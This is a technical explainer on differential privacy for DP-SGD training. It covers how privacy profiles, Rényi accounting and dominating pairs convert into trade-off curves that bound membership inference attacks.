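# Computing the Trade-Off Curve of DP-SGD from Its Privacy Profile and Privacy Accountants

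## DP-SGD, the privacy profile and the trade-off curve

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for computing on personal data. An algorithm that meets it has a random output, and adding or removing any one person's record changes the probabilities of its outputs only slightly. Someone who sees the output therefore learns little about whether that record was included. The standard dates from 2006, and the US Census Bureau, Google, Apple and Microsoft have adopted it. Machine learning models are usually trained to meet it with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits each training record's influence on the model and adds random noise at every step. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) set out the version that most private training still follows.

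Researchers normally describe the privacy of a DP-SGD run with two numbers, ε and δ, but the full guarantee is a curve. For each false-alarm rate an attacker accepts, the curve gives the lowest miss rate the attacker can achieve. The curve is useful mainly because it can show that a run protects people fairly well when ε and δ suggest almost no protection. It is hard to compute because a run consists of thousands of noisy steps, and no simple formula gives the curve for all of them together.

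### One training step

Training adjusts a long vector of model parameters to reduce a loss, a measure of the model's error on the training records. The gradient of the loss on one record is the direction in which a change of parameters would raise that error fastest. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent averages the gradients of a small random batch of records and moves the parameters the opposite way. DP-SGD does the following instead:

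1. It draws a batch by Poisson sampling, meaning that each of the N records enters independently with probability q. The size of the batch therefore varies around qN.
2. It computes the gradient g of each record in the batch and multiplies it by min(1, C/‖g‖). This leaves short gradients alone and shrinks long ones to length C, the clipping bound.
3. It sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
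4. It divides by qN, multiplies by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters.

Clipping ensures that a record in the batch shifts the sum by a vector of length at most C. Without it, one unusual record could shift the sum by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. The noise has standard deviation σC in every direction, so the ratio of shift to noise is at most 1/σ for any C. The number of parameters doesn't affect this bound, because only noise along the direction of the shift obscures it. The standard guarantee therefore depends only on the sampling rate q, the noise multiplier σ and the number of steps T.

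### Neighbouring datasets and the privacy profile

Two datasets are neighbours if one equals the other plus a single record. Some authors, including Dong, Roth and Su (2019) in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, instead call two datasets neighbours when one record has different values in each. The choice affects the computed privacy guarantee, because replacing a record can change the clipped sum by up to 2C, while adding or removing one can change it by at most C. Abadi and colleagues use the add-or-remove definition, as does most accounting for DP-SGD.

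Write P for the distribution of the output when the record is absent and Q for the distribution when it is present. The output here means everything that the run could reveal, including the model after each step as well as the final one. A mechanism (the field's word for a randomised algorithm) is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets and every set E of possible outputs,

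Q(E) ≤ e^ε P(E) + δ and P(E) ≤ e^ε Q(E) + δ.

With δ = 0, this bounds the ratio of the two probabilities for every output, however rare. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, points out that outputs of negligible probability can then dominate the analysis. With Gaussian noise, for example, the ratio grows without limit in the tails, so no finite ε works unless δ is positive. Practitioners usually choose δ well below 1/N. A mechanism that published one record at random would not be private, yet it would have δ = 1/N, as Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) note in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*.

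A DP-SGD run satisfies infinitely many such pairs. Its privacy profile δ(ε) is the smallest δ that works at each ε. For one pair of distributions the smallest δ in the first inequality is

sup over E of [Q(E) − e^ε P(E)],

which information theorists call the hockey-stick divergence, after the shape of the function max(0, t − e^ε) behind it. The profile of the mechanism is the largest value of this quantity over all neighbouring datasets, taken in both orders.

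The set E that attains the supremum contains exactly the outputs for which Q is more than e^ε times P. An output in E whose ratio Q/P is r adds only the fraction 1 − e^ε/r of its probability under Q to δ, so outputs just past the threshold add almost nothing. δ is therefore smaller than the probability under Q of landing in E, although people often treat the two as equal. Steinke gives the exact condition in this form, and the accounting methods depend on it.

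The profile also extends to negative ε. For a fixed pair of distributions P and Q, the values at negative ε encode the comparison with P and Q exchanged. Converting the profile to the trade-off curve requires its values at both negative and nonnegative ε.

### The attacker's test

ε and δ are hard to interpret on their own. What a person in the dataset would like to know is how well someone could detect their presence, and this is a question about a statistical test. The attacker sees the output and must choose between two hypotheses: the record was absent and the output came from P, or the record was present and the output came from Q. Statisticians would call the first the null hypothesis, and machine learning researchers call the whole exercise a membership inference attack.

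The attacker in this test knows the training procedure and every other record. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who also controls all the other training data. Real attackers know less, so the resulting bounds hold for them too.

A test is a rule φ that assigns to each output a probability of declaring the record present. Its false positive rate α is the average of φ under P, the chance of declaring an absent record present. Its false negative rate β is one minus the average of φ under Q, the chance of missing a present record. The true positive rate is 1 − β. The trade-off curve f(α) is the lowest β that any test can reach with a false positive rate of at most α. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test declares the record present when the likelihood ratio Q/P exceeds a threshold, randomizing at the threshold if necessary.

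A higher curve means more privacy, but no curve can rise above the line 1 − α, because an attacker can always reach that line by ignoring the output and declaring "present" with probability α. The curve never increases, because every test allowed at one false positive rate is also allowed at a higher one. It is also convex, because the attacker can choose at random between two tests and reach any point on the straight line between their error rates. Dong and colleagues show that a function from [0, 1] to [0, 1] is the trade-off curve of some pair of distributions exactly when it has these properties and is continuous, which only needs checking at α = 0.

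They build a definition of privacy on this. A mechanism is f-differentially private, or f-DP, if no pair of neighbouring datasets, in either order, has a trade-off curve below f. The older definition becomes a special case: (ε, δ)-differential privacy is the same as f-DP with

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε α, e^(−ε)(1 − δ − α)}.

This graph consists of two straight lines, a steep one near α = 0 and a nearly flat one after it. A complete privacy profile is equivalent to a complete trade-off curve. The curve is the upper envelope of all these two-line graphs.

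The other important example comes from two normal distributions with variance one, N(0, 1) for an absent record and N(μ, 1) for a present one. The best test declares "present" above some threshold t. Its false positive rate is 1 − Φ(t), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so a rate of α requires t = Φ⁻¹(1 − α). A draw from N(μ, 1) falls below that threshold with probability Φ(t − μ), which gives

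G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

A mechanism is μ-Gaussian differentially private, or μ-GDP, if it is f-DP with f = G_μ. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates at 7%, which they consider basically no privacy.

### A single pair against the whole curve

De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, and reached 81.4% accuracy. They used batches of 16,384 out of 50,000 images (q about 0.33), a noise multiplier σ of 9.4 and T = 2,000 steps, and they reported a guarantee of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. (They actually shuffled the images and went through them in order, while computing ε as if for Poisson sampling. This is common practice, and the figures below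 are for the Poisson version.)

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives the full trade-off curve for these settings. At a false positive rate of 10%, no attack on any record can have a true positive rate above 61%. The (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone would only bound the true positive rate at 99.95%.

That second figure is based on an ε of about 7.45. The published value of 8, which would give 99.97%, is somewhat too high because of the accounting method De and colleagues used. Correcting it barely narrows the gap, which is too large for a better value of ε to close.

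The gap comes from the choice of δ. Gomez and colleagues find that G_μ with μ = 1.57 follows the run's curve almost exactly, from below. Dong and colleagues give the matching profile,

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

and a few of its points show how much each pair would reveal by itself:

| ε | δ(ε) for μ = 1.57 | Highest true positive rate at 10% false positives, from this pair alone |
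|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 67% |
| 0.78 | 0.40 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.4% |
| 7.45 | 0.00001 | 99.95% |

All six pairs hold for the same run. The pair that yields the 61% has δ = 0.40, which no one would publish because it sounds disastrous when read as a probability of failure. The conventional tiny δ corresponds to a point on the profile that constrains the attacker only at extremely small false positive rates.

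The pair in the last row is of little use even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which an attacker might want in order to accuse particular people with confidence. At that rate, the Gaussian curve caps the true positive rate at about 6%, while the pair permits more than 99.9%.

The published pair is still a valid bound, and it may be the best one available for a mechanism about which nothing else is known. Much more is known about DP-SGD, however, and reporting only one pair leaves most of that information out.

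### From one step to thousands

For a single step the curve is easy to write down. With probability 1 − q the record is not in the batch, the output carries no information about it, and the false negative rate is 1 − α. With probability q it is in the batch, and in the worst case the attacker faces two normal distributions whose means lie 1/σ standard deviations apart. The same threshold is best in both cases, so the curve for detecting an added record is

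f(α) = (1 − q)(1 − α) + q G_{1/σ}(α).

With the settings of the CIFAR-10 run, one step raises the attacker's true positive rate from 10%, the rate for pure guessing, to at most 10.7%. After 2,000 steps, the rate is at most 61%.

Getting from the first number to the second requires composition, the release of several results computed from the same data, where each may depend on earlier ones. Dong and colleagues prove that if two mechanisms have the curves of the pairs (P, Q) and (P′, Q′), their composition has at worst the curve for telling P × P′ from Q × Q′. This bound is exact in general, and it is simple for Gaussian curves, where composing a μ₁-GDP mechanism with a μ₂-GDP mechanism gives a √(μ₁² + μ₂²)-GDP mechanism.

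If every record took part in every step (q = 1), T steps would be √T/σ-GDP by that rule. For σ = 9.4 and T = 2,000, this gives μ = 4.76, at which an attacker could keep both error rates below 1%. Random batches lower μ to about 1.57, but the formula no longer holds. Under Q, the output of each step follows a mixture of two normal distributions, and the product of 2,000 such mixtures has 2^2,000 components, one for every set of steps in which the record might have taken part. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the run is a sum of 2,000 random terms, and no closed formula is known for the distribution of that sum.

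One way to bound the privacy loss of a whole run is to summarise each step by an (ε, δ) pair and combine the pairs. The simplest rule adds up the εs and the δs, which is valid but very loose after thousands of steps. Even the better rules ignore the shape of the noise. Abadi and colleagues compared the strongest such rule then available with their own method, which tracks moments of the log-likelihood ratio across steps. For a run with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and T = 10,000, at δ = 10⁻⁵, the older rule gave an ε of about 9.34 and theirs gave 1.26. An algorithm that tracks privacy loss across steps is called an accountant, and the ε reported for a run can depend heavily on which accountant was used.

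## Turning a privacy profile into a trade-off curve

Most accountants return a privacy profile, often one point at a time, so users have to compute the trade-off curve themselves. A simple geometric construction converts the full profile into the exact curve, and reversing it recovers the profile. The conversion is harder when only a few points of the profile are available, or when the accountant tracks another quantity that gives only bounds on the profile.

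### Lines below the curve

Take a single pair of distributions P and Q, compared in this order only, with profile δ(ε). Then Q(E) ≤ e^ε P(E) + δ(ε) for every set E of outputs. The inequality also holds for randomised tests, because a randomised test is an average over sets. A test with false positive rate α and false negative rate β declares the record present with probability α under P and 1 − β under Q. Hence 1 − β ≤ e^ε α + δ(ε), or

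β ≥ 1 − δ(ε) − e^ε α.

The right-hand side is a straight line in α with intercept 1 − δ(ε) and slope −e^ε. No test can reach a point below this line, so the trade-off curve lies on or above it. Each real ε gives one such line.

Each line also touches the curve. Used as a test, the set of outputs where Q is more than e^ε times P turns the inequality into an equality, so its pair of error rates sits exactly on the line. A convex curve is the upper envelope of the lines that touch it from below, and the slopes −e^ε cover every negative number as ε runs over the real line. Therefore

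f(α) = sup over all real ε of [1 − δ(ε) − e^ε α].

If the curve has a flat stretch at β = 0, it appears as the limit ε → −∞.

To go the other way, raise a line of slope −e^ε until it touches f. Its height at α = 0 is then the minimum of f(α) + e^ε α, and this height must equal 1 − δ(ε). So

δ(ε) = 1 − min over α of [f(α) + e^ε α] = 1 + f*(−e^ε),

where f*(y), the largest value of yα − f(α) over α in [0, 1], is the convex conjugate of f. Dong and colleagues prove this formula for symmetric curves. Taking the conjugate of a convex function twice gives back the original function, which is why the conversion loses nothing in either direction.

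Where δ is differentiable, there is a formula for the touching point as well. At a given α the highest line is the one for which the derivative of 1 − δ(ε) − e^ε α with respect to ε is zero, which means −δ′(ε) = e^ε α. Solving for α and substituting into the line gives

α = −e^(−ε) δ′(ε) and β = 1 − δ(ε) + δ′(ε).

These two expressions trace out the curve as ε varies. α is the probability under P that log(Q/P) exceeds ε, and β is the probability under Q that it does not. If log(Q/P) equals ε with positive probability, δ has a kink at that ε and the line touches the curve along a segment. A corner in the curve corresponds to an interval of ε where δ is a straight-line function of e^ε.

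### Mirrored lines instead of negative ε

Lines with positive ε have slopes steeper than −1 and shape the left part of the curve, where false positives are rare, while lines with negative ε shape the right part. Published guarantees and most software cover only ε ≥ 0, which is enough if the curve is symmetric.

The reason lies in what happens when P and Q change places. Write δ̃ for the profile of the exchanged pair. Replacing each set E by its complement in the definition of δ(−ε) gives

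δ(−ε) = 1 − e^(−ε) + e^(−ε) δ̃(ε),

and the line at −ε becomes

β ≥ e^(−ε) (1 − δ̃(ε) − α).

This is the exchanged pair's line at +ε, reflected in the diagonal α = β. If the curve is symmetric, then δ̃ = δ, so each (ε, δ) with ε ≥ 0 gives two lines, the original and its mirror image. These are the two lines in the graph for a single (ε, δ) guarantee.

With random batches, DP-SGD's curve for telling P from Q differs from its curve for telling Q from P. A profile that takes the larger of the two values at each ε ≥ 0 is valid in both orders, and its lines and their reflections give a symmetric curve that is also valid in both. That curve follows the steep part down to slope −1, continues along a straight line of slope −1, and then repeats the steep part in reflection. It can lie below the exact curve for one order. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for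 Differential Privacy*, warn that Google's dp_accounting library handles adding and removing a record separately. Converting just one of the two results without symmetrising it gives a curve that holds for only one of the comparisons.

### The Gaussian case

For the Gaussian curve G_μ, differentiating the profile is easier than it looks. The two terms that contain the normal density cancel, which leaves δ′(ε) = −e^ε Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2). The touching point is then

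α = Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2) and β = Φ(ε/μ − μ/2),

and eliminating ε gives back the formula for G_μ.

Suppose μ = 1 and the attacker accepts a false positive rate of 0.1. Then ε + 1/2 must equal Φ⁻¹(0.9), about 1.28, so the touching line has ε ≈ 0.78. At this ε, the profile gives δ ≈ 0.171, and e^0.78 is about 2.18. The line's height at α = 0.1 is 1 − 0.171 − 0.218, or about 0.611. This equals the false negative rate of the best test, which detects a present record 39% of the time.

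Any other line gives a weaker bound at α = 0.1. The line at ε = 0, where δ ≈ 0.383, only guarantees a false negative rate of at least 0.517. At the conventional δ = 10⁻⁵, the profile has ε ≈ 4.4. The steep line for that pair is far below zero at α = 0.1, and the mirrored line has a height of about 0.9 × e^(−4.4), or 0.01. This pair alone therefore can't rule out a detection rate of 99%.

### Querying an accountant on a grid

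The envelope formula uses δ at every ε, but an accountant computes only one (ε, δ) pair per query. The simplest solution is to treat the accountant as a black box, compute ε for each δ in a chosen list, draw the two lines that each pair gives, and take the highest line at every α. This method works for any algorithm that has an accountant.

A finite list of (ε, δ) pairs gives a pessimistic curve. Each pair's line is a valid lower bound on f, so the highest of the lines is too, and leaving one out can only lower the result. The bound also stays valid if the accountant slightly overstates δ, because this only lowers the line. But an accountant that understates δ can produce lines that rise above the true curve, and a finer grid does not fix this.

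Joining a few points on the true curve with straight segments errs in the other direction. The derivative formulas give such points, but f is convex, so a segment between any two of them lies on or above f and the resulting curve overstates privacy.

The Gaussian example shows both errors. Suppose an analyst knows the profile for μ = 1 only at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1. At α = 0.1 the two lines have heights of 0.597 and 0.601, so the false negative rate is guaranteed to be at least 0.601. The lines touch the curve at (0.159, 0.500) and (0.067, 0.691), and the segment between these points has a height of 0.622 at α = 0.1. This is not a guarantee, because the true value is 0.611. A finer grid could raise the guaranteed rate by at most 0.021, the difference between 0.622 and 0.601.

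Kulynych and colleagues point out that joining sampled points with straight segments is safe for the profile, as long as one plots δ against e^ε. Both the profile and the trade-off curve are convex, so the segments lie too high on either graph. This understates privacy for the profile but overstates it for the trade-off curve. The highest of finitely many lines is the trade-off curve of the joined-up profile, so the grid method and the safe way of joining points give the same result.

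The grid does not need to be very fine near the right ε. At a fixed α, the height of the line is at its maximum there, so the error grows only with the square of the distance from that ε. In the example, a query at ε = 0.8 would already bring the bound within 0.0001 of the true value.

The placement of the grid points matters more. Evenly spaced values of δ are a poor choice for very small false positive rates. For μ = 1 and α = 10⁻⁵, the best test has a true positive rate of about 0.055%. With δ values of 0.01, 0.02 and so on, the guarantee would only limit it to about 1%, which is about 18 times too high. About 60 of the 100 values would also lie above δ(0) = 0.383, where the matching ε is negative and the mirrored lines already cover that part of the curve. Spacing the small values of δ by constant ratios avoids most of these problems.

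The method is slow for DP-SGD because each query covers the composition of thousands of steps. For T = 10,000 steps, Kulynych and colleagues needed about one minute on an ordinary desktop computer to evaluate the bound with 100 grid values, and about six minutes with 1,000. That is tolerable for a single finished run but much less so for choosing σ by trial, because each candidate needs new queries. Ten rounds of binary search on the finer grid would take an hour. Their own direct algorithm, which computes the curve from the distribution of the privacy losses, takes about half a second.

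### Rényi divergence and the moments accountant

Some accountants never compute the profile. For example, the moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues tracks exponential moments of log(Q/P). Ilya Mironov restated the idea in terms of Rényi divergence in 2017, and most people now describe it that way.

The Rényi divergence of order τ, for positive τ other than 1, is

D_τ(Q‖P) = (1/(τ − 1)) log E_P[(Q/P)^τ],

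where E_P is the average over outputs drawn from P. At τ = 1 it is defined by its limit, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(Q/P) under Q. Higher orders put more weight on outputs for which the ratio is large. A mechanism satisfies Rényi differential privacy with bound ρ at order τ if D_τ(Q‖P) and D_τ(P‖Q) are both at most ρ for all neighbouring datasets. Since a mechanism has a bound at every order, it has a whole Rényi profile ρ(τ).

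Bounds on this divergence add up under composition at each order. The likelihood ratio of two independent outputs together is the product of their individual ratios, the average of that product is the product of the averages, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The bounds also add up when later steps depend on earlier outputs. The moments accountant bounds the divergence of one step at a list of orders, multiplies each bound by T, and only then converts the result to an ε at the chosen δ.

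The original conversion relies on Markov's inequality. δ(ε) is at most the probability under Q that log(Q/P) exceeds ε, and for τ > 1 that probability is at most e^((τ−1)(ρ(τ)−ε)). Setting this equal to δ gives

ε = ρ(τ) + log(1/δ)/(τ − 1),

and the accountant uses the order with the smallest result. For two normal distributions a distance μ apart, ρ(τ) = τμ²/2. With μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the best order is about 5.8 and the formula gives ε ≈ 5.3, against the exact 4.4. Later conversions are tighter. Still, Gomez and colleagues note that going from Rényi divergences to (ε, δ) guarantees always loses something.

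### From Rényi bounds to error rates

A user who wants the trade-off curve can skip ε and δ altogether. Any test reduces the output of a run to one bit, "present" or "absent". That bit says "present" with probability α under P and 1 − β under Q. Processing an output can't increase a Rényi divergence, so the two one-bit distributions must obey the same bound ρ as the full outputs. For τ > 1 this means

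(1 − β)^τ α^(1−τ) + β^τ (1 − α)^(1−τ) ≤ e^((τ−1)ρ)

and, with P and Q exchanged,

α^τ (1 − β)^(1−τ) + (1 − α)^τ β^(1−τ) ≤ e^((τ−1)ρ).

For orders between 1/2 and 1, both inequalities reverse because the factor 1/(τ − 1) is negative. At τ = 1, the conditions bound the two Kullback–Leibler divergences. Orders below 1/2 add no further restriction, since each gives a weaker form of the condition for order 1 − τ.

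The pairs (α, β) that meet both conditions form a convex region of the unit square, symmetric about the diagonal. Its lower edge is the trade-off curve that a bound at one order guarantees. A mechanism with a full Rényi profile must satisfy the conditions at every order, so its error pairs lie in the intersection of all the regions. At each α, the lowest point of the intersection is the highest of the single-order edges. (An appendix by Gomez and colleagues instead prescribes the lowest. That is safe but nearly useless: for Gaussian noise the bounds grow without limit as τ increases, and the lowest edge sinks to zero.)

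For μ = 1 and α = 0.1, the Rényi guarantee of order 1 implies a false negative rate of at least about 0.505, order 2 about 0.507, and the best order, close to 1.5, about 0.516. The true value is 0.611. The entire Rényi profile therefore gives a slightly weaker bound at this point than the single line at ε = 0, which gave 0.517.

### Why no better conversion exists

No other way of combining the orders can close this gap. Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*, settling a conjecture from 2022. They show that among all rules that take a Rényi profile and return a trade-off curve valid for every mechanism with that profile, the intersection rule gives the highest curve at every α.

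The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some rule guaranteed a higher false negative rate at some α₀ than the intersection rule's value, β₀. The point (α₀, β₀) lies on the edge of the intersection. Consider a mechanism that outputs a single bit, equal to 1 with probability α₀ when the record is absent and 1 − β₀ when it is present. This is a form of randomised response, a survey technique in which respondents add random noise to their answers to a sensitive question.

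This mechanism outputs a single bit, which is already a test result, so its Rényi divergences are exactly those in the conditions above. The point (α₀, β₀) belongs to every region, so it satisfies those conditions at every order, and the one-bit mechanism therefore meets the whole Rényi profile. But an attacker who declares "present" whenever the bit is 1 has error rates of exactly α₀ and β₀. The supposedly better rule is invalid because it excluded this pair of error rates.

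The one-bit mechanism may differ from one α₀ to another, and no single mechanism has to attain the whole curve. This doesn't weaken the theorem, since a valid rule must hold for all of these mechanisms.

### What the Rényi profile leaves out

In the Gaussian example, the loss arises because the profile sets only upper limits on the divergences, so a mechanism that behaves nothing like Gaussian noise can satisfy it while staying far below most of those limits. The one-bit mechanism that blocks any improvement at α = 0.1 outputs a 1 with probability 10% without the record and about 48% with it. Its divergence at order 1.5 is 0.75, the most that the Gaussian profile allows, but at order 10 it is only about 1.5, where the profile allows 5.

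If one knew instead that the divergences equalled τ/2 at every order, only the Gaussian curve would fit, because these exponential moments together determine the distribution of log(Q/P). Upper bounds on the divergences do not determine that distribution. For DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, one can usually do better by working with the actual distribution of the log-likelihood ratio instead of reducing it to moments.

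The accuracy lost in the reduction depends on the mechanism. Riess and colleagues show that the conversion recovers the exact curve for symmetric randomised response, which reports a bit correctly with the same probability whether it is 0 or 1. For the Gaussian mechanism, the converted curve stays visibly below the exact one.

Gomez and colleagues measured the loss for the CIFAR-10 run by how far the true curve has to move, down and to the left by equal amounts, before no part of it lies above the reported guarantee. The distance was 0.208 for the Rényi profile, hardly better than the 0.217 for a single (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10⁻⁵.

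The gap of 0.208 overstates how loose Rényi accounting is. Gomez and colleagues found the region conditions slow and numerically unstable, so they used a faster formula that goes through the privacy profile. Much of the gap seems to come from that formula. For a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1.57, which matches the run closely, the two error rates on the exact curve are equal at 21.6%. The intersection rule gives 16.1%, from the condition at order 1/2, so the gap at this point is about 0.055. Software that used only orders above 1 could guarantee no more than 14.8%.

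Speed is no longer much of a reason to avoid the computation either. Riess and colleagues have released a stable implementation that takes a few milliseconds per order for a thousand values of α, or a few hundred milliseconds for a hundred orders.

### Where Rényi bounds are still the best available

Rényi accounting is still used despite these drawbacks, partly because some analyses exist only in Rényi form, including several methods for private hyperparameter tuning and for tracking the privacy loss of individual records. For batches of a fixed size, a Rényi accountant can even give tighter bounds than accountants that lose nothing in composition.

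Another reason is adaptivity. Ordinary composition lets each step's computation depend on earlier outputs but fixes each step's privacy guarantee in advance. An engineer may want, for instance, to lower the noise when training stalls and to stop when the privacy budget runs out. In *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) prove that composing the curves of the steps actually taken, and halting before the result falls below a target curve, is invalid in general and fails even for the noisy, subsampled steps of DP-SGD.

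The problem arises when trade-off curves cross, so that neither option is more private at every false positive rate. In the counterexample, with q = 0.5, the first step can be followed either by two equally noisy steps or by one very noisy step and then one with hardly any noise. The curves of these two continuations cross. A rule that chooses between them based on the first output can combine the weak parts of both, which pushes the overall curve below the target even though either continuation would have met it if fixed in advance.

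Rényi bounds avoid the problem because at any one order each bound is a single number, and two numbers can always be compared. Adding up the bounds and stopping at a limit is valid under full adaptivity, and Tran and colleagues describe this as the state of the art for fully adaptive runs. They don't think adaptivity makes the resulting slack unavoidable. Their approximate rule, based on a central limit theorem, gives tighter guarantees in the limits of very low and very high sampling rates. At realistic rates it understates the privacy loss, so it can't yet replace the Rényi bounds in practice.

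## The worst case for one training step and for many

To avoid the losses of Rényi accounting, an accountant must work with the distribution of log(Q/P) itself. In a real training run, that distribution depends on the dataset, the record and every gradient. A privacy guarantee must hold for every possible case, and there are too many to check one by one. Accountants therefore analyse two simple distributions on the real line that are at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs of a training step on any neighbouring datasets. They then compose T copies of this pair.

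### Dominating pairs

Zhu, Dong and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function*, call such distributions a dominating pair. Write M₀ for a mechanism's output distribution on some dataset and M₁ for its output distribution once a record has joined. The pair (P, Q) dominates the mechanism if, for every such M₀ and M₁ and every real ε,

sup over E of [M₁(E) − e^ε M₀(E)] ≤ sup over E of [Q(E) − e^ε P(E)].

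In terms of error rates, the trade-off curve for M₀ and M₁ never falls below the curve for P and Q.

Zhu and colleagues prove that every mechanism has a dominating pair (P, Q) whose profile matches the mechanism's own at every ε. P and Q need not be the mechanism's outputs on any actual dataset. This matters because the worst dataset may change with ε, in which case no single dataset represents the whole profile.

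### The pair for one step

Divide the noisy gradient sum by the clipping bound C. The noise then has standard deviation σ in every direction, and the record's clipped gradient is a vector v of length at most 1. For a step with Poisson sampling, the dominating pair is

P = N(0, σ²) and Q = (1 − q) N(0, σ²) + q N(1, σ²).

This pair covers every dataset and every gradient because a single draw from it is enough to simulate the real step. Suppose someone receives a number from P or Q without knowing which. They can do the following:

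1. Multiply the number by ‖v‖ and add independent Gaussian noise with variance σ²(1 − ‖v‖²). This shrinks a shift of 1 to ‖v‖ and keeps the total noise variance at σ².
2. Place the result along the direction of v and fill all other directions with fresh Gaussian noise.
3. Draw a batch from the other records by Poisson sampling and add its clipped gradients.

The result has exactly the same distribution as the real noisy sum, computed without the record if the number came from P and with it if the number came from Q. The real output is therefore no easier to classify than the number, because any method that classifies the output works equally well on the number once it is converted.

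The last operation relies on Poisson sampling. One record's presence has no effect on which others enter the batch, so the simulator can draw the other records separately. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) uses the same operation in a similar proof. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) also proves that the one-dimensional pair covers gradients with many coordinates.

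No smaller pair would suffice, because if every other record has a zero gradient and the record in question has a gradient of length C, the component of the noisy sum along that gradient follows P or Q exactly.

Because Q is a mixture, the pair's trade-off curve is the one-step curve given earlier:

f(α) = (1 − q)(1 − α) + q G_{1/σ}(α).

For q = 0.01, σ = 1 and α = 0.1, the Gaussian term G₁(0.1) is about 0.611, and f(0.1) is about 0.891 + 0.006 = 0.897. Guessing has a false negative rate of 0.9, so one step gives the attacker very little advantage over guessing.

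An attacker might instead take the record's presence as the null hypothesis and look for evidence of its absence. This swaps the two kinds of error, so the curve becomes the inverse function f⁻¹. It has no simple formula, but solving f(t) = 0.1 numerically gives f⁻¹(0.1) ≈ 0.899. The attacker's gain over guessing is about 0.0009 when presence is the null hypothesis and 0.0029 when absence is. A very large output is strong evidence that the record was used in the step, but no output value can be strong evidence that the record is missing from the dataset, because even a record in the dataset is left out of 99% of the steps.

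### The privacy loss

The ratio of the two densities at an output x gives the privacy loss

ℓ(x) = log(1 − q + q e^((2x − 1)/(2σ²))).

The privacy loss variable X is ℓ(x) for x drawn from P, and Y is ℓ(x) for x drawn from Q. With q = 0.01 and σ = 1, the loss is about −0.004 at x = 0, 0.006 at x = 1 and 0.28 at x = 4. The loss has no upper limit, but it never falls below log(1 − q), about −0.01.

The fraction 1 − e^ε/r that an output with likelihood ratio r contributes to δ(ε) becomes 1 − e^(ε−Y), so the profile is an average over Y:

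δ(ε) = E[(1 − e^(ε−Y))₊],

where (·)₊ turns negative values into zero. With P and Q exchanged, the same argument gives E[(1 − e^(ε+X))₊]. X and Y are not separate pieces of information, since the density of Y at any value y is e^y times the density of X there.

Accounting software usually calls the first profile the "remove" direction and the second the "add" direction, depending on whether the dataset with the record comes first or second in the inequality. Because X never falls below log(1 − q), the add profile of a single step is exactly zero once ε reaches −log(1 − q), about 0.01 in the example. At that ε the remove profile is still about 0.0019, and it stays positive for every larger ε.

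### Composition adds the losses

For T independent draws, all from P or all from Q, the privacy losses add up, and the profile of the whole sequence is

δ(ε) = E[(1 − e^(ε−(Y₁+…+Y_T)))₊],

where Y₁, …, Y_T are independent copies of Y. An accountant thus has to find the distribution of a sum of independent random variables, which it can do numerically.

The steps of a real run are not independent, since each gradient depends on the model that earlier steps produced. Zhu and colleagues prove that the product pair still dominates. Consider two steps, and suppose the first output x has loss ℓ₁(x). Writing out the joint densities shows that the δ of both steps together at ε is an average, over first outputs from the dataset with the record, of

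the second step's δ at ε − ℓ₁(x), given x.

If the pair (P′, Q′) dominates the second step for every first output x, then replacing the second step with this pair can't lower any term of the average. The second step then no longer depends on x, so we can apply the same argument with the two steps in the opposite order and replace the first step with its own dominating pair. Repeating the argument extends the result to T steps.

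The proof also requires domination at negative ε, because ε − ℓ₁(x) is negative when the first loss exceeds ε. A pair checked only at ε ≥ 0 gives no bound in that case. An early version of the paper defined dominating pairs using only ε ≥ 0, and Zhu and colleagues credit anonymous reviewers with catching the problem.

DP-SGD meets the condition if the sampling rate and noise multiplier are fixed in advance, because clipping limits the record's gradient to length C whatever the current model is. The bound for a whole run is also exact in the worst case, where the record's gradient has length C and the same direction at every step and all other gradients are zero.

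### Adding and removing a record

Let f_T be the curve for telling apart T draws from P and T draws from Q, and f_T⁻¹ the curve with the hypotheses exchanged. A guarantee for both directions can be no higher than the lower of the two curves at each α. The lower of two convex curves may not be convex, as Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019) point out for a single step in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*. The computation therefore ends by taking the convex envelope, the highest convex curve that lies on or below both.

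In *Sharp Composition Bounds for Gaussian Differential Privacy via Edgeworth Expansion*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2020) follow this order, composing the one-directional curve first and combining it with its inverse at the end. Zhu and colleagues do the equivalent with privacy profiles, composing the add and remove pairs separately and taking the larger δ at each ε. Composing both pairs doubles the computation, but if the whole of f_T is already known, exchanging its axes gives the other curve.

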